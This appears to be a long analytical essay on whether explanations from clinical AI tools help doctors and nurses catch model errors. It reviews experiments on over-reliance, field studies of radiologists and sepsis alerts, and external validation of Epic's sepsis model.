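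*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) measured several of these outcomes among 116 clinicians, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The study's model detects features that dermatologists already use, such as thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. The explanation names the features and outlines them on the picture. This answers part of Rudin's objection to heat maps, because the doctor learns which features the model reported as well as where it located them.

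The clinicians worked first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

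Explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the model's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own decisions by 12.3%. These increases and the small rise in overall agreement were statistically significant, but the changes in accuracy and in agreement with wrong diagnoses were not. The clinicians also trusted the model equally whether its reported confidence in a prediction was high or low.

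Doctors' stated views of an explanation may also be a poor guide to how they use it. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases without help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with a model's suggested doses, and some with the model's doses and a list of the inputs that had most influenced them. Compared with prescriptions made without help, doctors changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour when they saw the model's suggestion alone and 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. The average change in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation.

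The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely she followed the explained advice. Several complained that the inputs listed in the explanations made no physiological sense, yet the advice shifted the group's doses about as much as it did without a list. The doctors averaged 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without, so they may not have studied it for long. The experiment can't show whether their decisions improved, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

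Many studies measure trust. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found a positive association in four of seven imaging studies. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the model too little before. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that good explanations may partly make up for trust lost through poor reliability. Hospitals should be wary of this effect because doctors are right to trust a model less after seeing it fail repeatedly.

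### How a better average can hide more over-reliance

Suppose a model gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients. When doctors see only its advice, they accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 55%. For simplicity, assume that doctors who reject a wrong answer always find the right one, and that doctors who reject a right answer always make a mistake.

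| Patients | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 9 |
| Total agreement | 72 | 83 |
| Total correct decisions | 76 | 81 |

Agreement and average accuracy both rise, so a report that gave only the totals would make the explanation look like a clear success. But when the model fails, doctors now make 11 errors instead of 8. If *a* is the share of patients the model gets right,

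change in doctors' accuracy = *a* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice).

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its explanations raise the share of correct decisions by doctors by 10 percentage points when it is right and lower it by 15 points when it is wrong. The net gain is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.15, or 5 percentage points. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the gain would be zero. If a new scanner reduced its accuracy to 50%, doctors would make 2.5 fewer correct decisions per 100 with the explanations than without them, even though neither the explanations nor the doctors' response to them had changed. The benefit of a persuasive explanation therefore depends on how reliable the model is, which a hospital has to test.

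The average also weights all mistakes equally. If the eight extra correct decisions each spared a patient a follow-up scan and the three extra errors were missed cancers, many doctors would turn the explanations off.

### When the advice is right

Some experiments test explanations only in the favourable case, when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians correct advice about chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where the problem was. They also varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI system or a radiologist. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among emergency and internal medicine physicians. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

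This is reasonable evidence that pointing to an abnormality helps doctors who read fewer X-rays recognise it. But every piece of advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the same marks would have made wrong advice more convincing.

In a 2024 experiment publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was wrong in two cases. Some saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to show a real difference.

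The physicians also accepted advice with boxes more quickly, whether or not it was right, though they did not rate it as significantly more useful. The form of an explanation can therefore change how readily doctors accept advice without their noticing. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer. No group received advice alone, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes were better than no explanation.

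### Written reasons

Language models can now give doctors written reasons for a finding instead of a heat map. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of explanation among 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images: 20 with the model's suggested finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on 70% of them. The written reasons came from a fairly small model trained on sentences from radiology reports.

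Average accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only written reasons were about 6 points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps, and 7 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants liked the written reasons best. They judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate.

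Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a model might accurately describe a white patch in the lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is an infection. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation scored well, participants were 10 points more likely to agree with the model than when they had no explanation. Checking each statement against the X-ray would not have protected them, because most of the statements were true.

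Explanations helped most when they were good for correct advice and bad for wrong advice. In those cases, written reasons and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the advice, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. A hospital can't show only the explanations that match the advice, because it would first need to know when the model was wrong. The researchers selected images to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often explanations would mislead doctors in ordinary use.

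Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than that of those given the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

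Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice give little support for this. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's first answer | 75% | 65% | 80% |
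| Radiologists followed it when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only its answer. They did better partly because they accepted more of its correct diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 otherwise. If about nine in ten radiologists accept a correct diagnosis, the extra one could account for as much as 4.5 points of the 7.2-point improvement.

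Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. They note that this restriction also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference. The reasoning may well have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

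GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so almost anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and models will be more accurate than doctors on more tasks as they improve. Persuasive explanations will then be more useful on average, but doctors will get less practice at noticing the remaining errors.

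Radiologists who received the ranked list of diagnoses followed the model's first answer in most of the cases where it was wrong. The list was meant to help doctors consider several possible diagnoses, as they are trained to do, but it may have had the opposite effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so that doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

### Whether researchers tested poor explanations

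Defenders of explainable AI can reply that most of these experiments tested bad explanations, so the results don't show that better ones would also fail. Heat maps often miss the abnormality, and Nagendran and colleagues admit that a list of important inputs is a very basic form of explanation.

Some evidence suggests that explanations improve clinicians' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the melanoma experiment with an improved model and 76 dermatologists. The earlier version displayed every feature the model flagged, including doubtful ones, while the new version displayed only the explanation with the highest model confidence. This time the dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation.

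Each dermatologist judged only 16 images, so the gain amounts to less than half an image per person. All of them saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so practice may have contributed. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to matter much, because physicians are poor at remembering medical images. A control group that judged the images twice without explanations would have addressed the problem better.

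The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations on the screen, dermatologists fixed their gaze on an average of 23 points when they disagreed with the model and 17 when they agreed. This suggests that they examined a case more closely when they had reason to doubt the advice. A doctor who makes the same mistake as the model may therefore not look at the explanation long enough to find the error.

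The defenders' reply is less convincing when the advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the body, which is about as clear a sign of error as a heat map can provide. In the experiment that RSNA publicised, expert radiologists created the boxes and comparison images, yet physicians still answered only about a quarter of cases correctly when the advice was wrong. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, explanations with more correct information made wrong advice harder to reject.

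Clearer and more medically plausible explanations help doctors accept correct answers but don't necessarily help them spot wrong ones. A model trained to write like a radiologist may even make errors harder to spot, because it learns to produce convincing sentences for whatever diagnosis it outputs.

Researchers could include sham explanations, much as drug trials include placebos, to find out whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people follow advice more, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used sham explanations in 10 cases, randomly reassigning the importance scores among the patient's data without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are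 too few to settle the question, but larger experiments could easily use the same design.

### What the reviews count

The reviews also differ on accuracy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The review of medical imaging found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies.

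The imaging review draws mostly on comparisons of doctors' accuracy before and after they received help, so a gain attributed to the explanation may come from the advice itself. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians were about 7 points more accurate with an explained diagnosis than when working alone, but about 6 of those points came from the diagnosis and less than one from the explanation. Counting studies also gives an experiment with a dozen doctors the same weight as one with several hundred.

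Evidence on language models is also unsettled. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, which found that the benefits of working with these models depended on the task and remained very uncertain. This finding covers the models' help in general, of which explanations are only one part.

### From vignettes to the ward

Almost all of these experiments use vignettes. Participants can't examine the patient, order another test or wait an hour to see what happens, as a doctor might when she doubts the advice, so vignettes may exaggerate over-reliance. They may also understate it, because participants know they are being studied and nobody interrupts them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models comes from written cases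 or structured tasks, not from advice given while a doctor is still questioning the patient.

Some researchers have built more realistic tests. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examine a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit while an experimenter plays the nurse and asks for a prescription. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a similar simulation changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing a model's suggestion. Advice clearly still influences doctors in these more realistic conditions, so the vignette studies' findings are probably right on this point.

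Explanations also take time to read. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 36 seconds on an X-ray with the advice alone and 43 seconds with written reasons and a heat map, a difference of about 12 minutes over 100 X-rays. A busy doctor might skip the explanations, so that they have no effect on her decision, or glance at them just long enough to feel reassured.

The experiments also include many more errors than a good model would make. The model was wrong in 30% of Kayser and colleagues' cases, and Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model for half of the vignettes that included predictions. A doctor who meets one error in 50 cases may stop looking for them. But she may also learn over several months which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes, especially if she finds out how her patients fared. Cinà and colleagues hope that people will learn to allow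 for the failings of explanations in this way. Single sessions can't test that, so researchers would need to train clinicians, give them regular feedback and then measure again how often they follow wrong advice.

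## How clinicians reason about systems they cannot inspect

Other researchers have watched clinicians use opaque tools at work, interviewed them after months of use, or asked them to think aloud while working through real cases. These studies rarely establish which decisions were correct, so they are better evidence of how clinicians judge these tools than of whether their judgments are accurate.

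### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a large American teaching hospital it calls Urbanside. The researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, studied 40 radiologists and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and a third judged the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. Each department had a neural network that had good published results but provided no explanation for its outputs. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output.

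In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. The radiologists couldn't tell why, and felt less certain than before they saw its results. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses.

On a CT scan, a lung nodule looks like a small white circle, as do hundreds of normal blood vessels and bits of bone. Radiologists tell them apart by scrolling through thin slices of the scan, because a vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule abruptly disappears. They can also change the contrast and compare earlier scans. When the tool circled a spot they hadn't marked, they repeated these checks on it. In one case the tool circled three such spots, and the radiologist rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist recognised two unexpected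 marks as normal bone and confidently dismissed them.

Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", although the radiologists never learned how the tool reached its answers. They could test each answer against the CT scan because the tool made a narrow claim about one spot, and the scan contained plenty of other evidence about that spot.

The breast radiologists had less evidence and less time. Each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes each. They had more trouble deciding whether an abnormality was cancer than spotting it, and the tool's marks didn't help them understand why one speck of calcium was suspicious when others looked identical. After years of reviewing marks that didn't seem useful, they usually glanced at them and moved on. They didn't use the tool to rule out cancer either. If an area worried a radiologist,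 she would go ahead with a biopsy even if the tool hadn't marked it.

The radiologists may sometimes have been wrong to ignore the tool. One called a patient back for more images because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but without long-term follow-up nobody could be sure the spot was harmless.

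The bone-age radiologists compared a single X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. Their tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, and they couldn't see how anyone could get such precision from the picture. One radiologist put a boy's bone age at 8 or 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She rechecked the same X-ray and textbook, learned nothing new and kept her own answer. The tool gave one age for the whole hand, so she had no particular spot to examine. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases about whether a child's bone age was normal, so many of these disagreements may not have affected the diagnosis.

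The radiologists wondered whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which some of them trusted less than the finger bones. A faithful heat map could have answered their question, though it would not have shown whose estimate was right. Developers could produce heat maps for the underlying algorithm, but Urbanside's version didn't include them.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists engaged with their tool: it reduced their uncertainty, they had enough time, and their scans gave them more to check. The departments had similar attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Three departments in one hospital are too few to show which reason mattered most.

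A leader of AI research at Urbanside told Lebovitz and colleagues that doctors don't need explanations if a tool performs well. All three tools had performed well in published tests, yet two of the departments hardly used them. Good test results are evidently not enough to make doctors use a tool. This doesn't settle whether they should, and the study doesn't show that the lung radiologists became more accurate. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, one of them put the case aside, called a technician and finished her report only reluctantly. She may have been right to value the tool's second opinion, or become too dependent on it.

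Hospitals can also limit a tool's role from the start. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) followed the early stages of a project at a Danish hospital that treats acute strokes, with about 60 hours of observation between 2019 and 2024. The hospital explored using Apollo, a commercial system that reads brain MRI scans, to help staff set priorities and direct their attention during a scan, but not as an authority on the diagnosis.

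### Learning one baby's pattern

A nurse may watch the same patient's score for weeks, whereas a radiologist usually judges a scan once. *Predictive data and experiential knowledge in the neonatal intensive care unit* (Maiers, 2017) is based on a year of observing and interviewing a team that develops prediction algorithms and the clinicians who use them to care for premature and sick babies. The system, which Maiers calls Horizon, uses a baby's vital signs to estimate how likely an infection is within the next 24 hours. Its scores run from 1 to 7, according to *Decoding Risk* (Maiers, 2016), an earlier account based on 60 hours of observation and 11 interviews.

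Clinicians interpreted the score in light of what they knew about each baby, which Maiers calls a conditioned reading. One clinician told Maiers about a nurse who was alarmed by a score of 3 for a baby she had never cared for. The clinician reassured her that this baby's score rose to 3 every night and came back down.

This is good reasoning if the pattern is real. Suppose a baby has a 2% chance of infection on any night, and the score reaches 3 on 90% of healthy nights and 95% of infected ones. A score of 3 then raises the chance of infection only to 2.1%. For a baby who reaches 3 on 5% of healthy nights, the same score would raise the chance to 28%. A nurse who knows the baby can tell these cases apart without knowing how Horizon works.

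But familiarity can also lead staff to miss an infection. Another clinician recalled babies who deteriorated after staff had attributed their raised scores to something else, or had stopped noticing the scores because they had been high for days. If an infection develops slowly, staff may come to see the rising score as normal for that baby.

Clinicians also combined the score with what they could see and feel. Anthony, a nurse, noticed that a baby had digested very little of its last feed, that the remaining fluid looked bloody, and that the baby's stomach was rounder and firmer than it had been three hours earlier. After his shift, the Horizon score jumped, the baby's temperature began to rise, and the night staff tested for sepsis. Maiers argues that hospitals committed to evidence-based medicine take numbers more seriously than a nurse's impressions. A raised score can therefore help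 a nurse persuade others, and herself, that a baby is ill.

Horizon's developers intended its score to warn staff of an infection before other signs appeared, but clinicians rarely described it as the first sign. They mostly used it to confirm or dismiss a suspicion they already had. If the score was low, they might decide not to treat a baby whose symptoms had worried them. This use is more dangerous than the intended one, because a falsely low score could delay antibiotics for a baby who already looked unwell.

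### Arguing with treatment advice

Treatment advice is harder to judge than a warning, because often nobody learns what would have happened under a different treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports on 24 intensive care clinicians who thought aloud while deciding how to treat four past patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician, a research model. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group, based on which treatments were associated with survival in past records. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

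| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often accepted part of the advice and rejected the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely when unsure, and otherwise ignored it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

A clinician who negotiated might agree to give a vasopressor but wait an hour or two to see whether fluids worked first. Another agreed with the model's general plan and was glad to let it set the fluid dose. This may have been a poor choice of what to delegate, because the developers had grouped past doses into five levels, most of them low by the clinicians' standards. The third level was 75 ml over four hours, which another clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Clinicians could see that such a dose was odd without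 knowing how the developers had produced it.

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. Raising a patient's legs sends blood back towards the heart, and the response helps show whether more fluid would be useful. An ultrasound scan can also help. The model had access to neither result, so a doctor at the bedside could settle some disagreements with better evidence.

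Even the clinicians who negotiated tended to trust the model equally for every patient, although a model may be less reliable for some kinds of patient than for others. But they had only three cases with advice, which gave them little chance to learn where the model was weak.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined how separate pieces of information from a model affect a doctor's thinking. They observed six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) to think aloud as they worked through four complicated sepsis cases. For three of the cases, each fellow had software that compared the patient with 100 similar past patients. Depending on the version, it showed the patient's unusual features, the risk of death or further treatment, or what other doctors had done.

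In one case, every version of the software mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw a mention considered giving them, compared with one of the six who worked without the software. Nine of the 12 then gave them. Listing an option can therefore influence a decision, even if the doctor sees no argument for it.

Disagreement could also be useful. One fellow rejected advice to withhold vasopressors and, while explaining why, worked out that the patient's liver disease might be damaging her kidneys, so that she needed a higher blood pressure. Other fellows began to doubt their plan when they saw that few doctors had chosen it. Such doubt may help doctors catch an unusual mistake, but it may also lead them to abandon a plan that suits an unusual patient.

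Doctors in both studies also described testing a plan by giving a small amount of fluid, watching the patient's response and then deciding what to do next. This can settle a disagreement with a model within an hour or two, if the patient can safely wait.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians tried a system that shows its predictions with written recommendations. Junior clinicians used it to organise their analysis, while experts looked for faults in its logic. The 2023 study found no such link with seniority, and the two clinicians who trusted the model most were both senior physicians. Neither study measured whether clinicians made better decisions with the model, and it is unclear who handles such advice best.

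### What clinicians' checks can catch

Clinicians at these hospitals used many of the same methods, and each method leaves some faults undetected.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the chart or scan | An alert that conflicts with recorded findings | Errors in the record, and faults that affect the clinician's judgement too |
| Examining the patient | Signs that the model has no data on | Illness that has not yet produced signs |
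| Remembering past alerts | Frequent false alarms for one patient or type of patient | Rare faults, gradual changes and patients the model never flagged |
| Guessing the inputs | Alerts that repeat what the clinician already knows | Anything, if the guess is wrong |
| Asking a colleague | Problems that someone else has noticed | Mistakes that the whole team shares |
| Ignoring the tool | Nothing | Every correct warning that the clinician would not have thought of |

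Users of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning system for sepsis, relied on several of these methods. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used the system for at least six months at a 285-bed American community hospital. None fully understood the model, but they didn't think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how the developers had tested it.

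Some of the researchers had helped to develop TREWS, and staff at this hospital used it with unusual consistency. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, clinicians at another hospital, which had not yet introduced its sepsis alert, wanted to know which factors went into the predictions. Experience with an alert may make such information seem less necessary, or clinicians may ask for more in an interview than they would use on a busy ward. TREWS put stars beside the measurements that had most influenced an alert, but Henry and colleagues found that clinicians had little time to explore such features.

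Clinicians' memory of past alerts is useful but imprecise. In a later evaluation of TREWS at five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. Suppose a software update cut that to 25%. A doctor who was used to about 8 correct alerts in every 20 would still have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing at least 8 in the next 20. She could easily miss the change, but a hospital that pooled all its clinicians' results would soon notice it.

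People who guess how a model works can be badly wrong. TREWS combined many measurements and the patient's history into a single learned score, but some users thought it simply checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, like the hospital's previous alert. A doctor who believed this might see that no single result was very abnormal and dismiss an alert based on the combination. In the 2023 study, one physician assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, but had to reconsider when the explanation listed a blood test of kidney function instead. The Duke physician who suspected the blood cultures had a more accurate idea of how the model worked.

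*AI enters the exam room*, a 2026 Scientific American article that relies heavily on nurses' own accounts, describes how Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, judged a device by its inputs. Her unit tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe knew that the early signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the sensor measured, so she could see without an explanation of the algorithm that it would probably detect a stroke too late. The hospital says it decided against the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

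The value of a colleague's opinion depends on what she has checked. She may find something new if she examines the patient herself, but if she only passes on the tool's reputation, a whole ward can come to share one person's mistake. Many TREWS users started using the system because a colleague or head of department recommended it. One emergency physician wanted better evidence and asked whether the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own.

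Several TREWS users valued examining the patient above anything on the screen. The developers made this easier by having TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that the doctor would have something to verify, but this delays the warning. At Duke, where the model could flag patients sooner, nurses sometimes had almost nothing to show the physician.

Ignoring a tool saves time, and may be reasonable if most of its alerts are false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 remote radiologists, found that a third thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits of their brain-bleed detector. Respondents were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them. But agreement doesn't change the diagnosis, and if the doctor and the tool have both missed the same bleed,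 it makes the doctor more confident in the mistake.

A clinician who habitually ignores a tool won't notice if it improves. Urbanside's mammography software received many updates, but the radiologists still judged it by years of disappointing results. Ignoring alarms is more dangerous. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. Staff sometimes disabled or ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated real deterioration.

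### When staffing, rank or protocol prevents a check

Clinicians can use these methods only if they have time to check and permission to act on what they find. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman in his emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

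This is one nurse's testimony about an event some years ago. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed her. Still, his concern was medically reasonable. Guidelines typically recommend about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight for septic patients with low blood pressure, or 1.8 litres for a 60 kg patient.

Explaining the alert would probably not have helped. The woman may well have had sepsis, and low blood pressure would have been a sensible reason for the alert. The danger came from a protocol that turned the alert into an order for fluids before anyone had considered her kidneys. Hart found the problem by looking at her, but he could not change the order himself. If the physician had not been within earshot, the outcome would have depended on whether Hart kept refusing or the charge nurse gave way.

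Protocols can also protect patients from a bad recommendation. In the 2023 study, eight clinicians expected the model to follow the sepsis guidelines, and some rejected its advice because it did not. Sivaraman and colleagues also found that doctors were unlikely to let a model change decisions already settled by guidelines or hospital rules. They were more open to its advice on decisions where practice varied, such as how much fluid to give. Some TREWS users worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed.

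Staffing can limit checks even when a hospital requires them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California who serves on a rapid response team, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Staff must assess each alert at the bedside, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. By his estimate, these alerts are right far more often than Duke's red cards were, so he is objecting to the time they take as much as to their accuracy. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, says that it tests its AI monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

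Rank affects whether a nurse voices her doubts. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. It classed 27% as inclined to trust AI too much, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts but felt the least safe speaking up in their teams. The survey measured intentions at a single time, so it can't show whether the resistant nurses overrode more alerts, or whether feeling unsafe made them resistant. A nurse who distrusts an alert but is afraid to say so may quietly ignore it, so neither her colleagues nor the developers will learn what she noticed.

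## Whether testing catches the failures that matter

A hospital can look for a model's faults by comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients, without waiting for nurses and doctors to report problems. The case for relying on tests assumes that somebody makes this comparison before many patients depend on the model, and that it reveals the faults that could harm them. For the most widely used sepsis model in American hospitals, the comparison came after many patients already depended on it.

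### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside those records and regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested setting the threshold for alerting staff between 5 and 8. Fierce Healthcare reports that by 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

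Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

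Doctors had often already started treating the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

The two AUROC figures differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

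Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed even more patients. Raising the threshold could not have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs. The formula was a form of logistic regression, one of the more readable kinds of model, but a list of weights doesn't show how many septic patients a model will miss. If Epic is right about the access, hundreds of hospitals could have read the formula, yet its poor performance became public only through a test.

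### Accuracy borrowed from doctors

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the same model identified septic patients at Michigan before their doctors began to act. The study treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the 3,766 stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

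| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the definition and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing before doctors had acted. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already decided to treat an infection.

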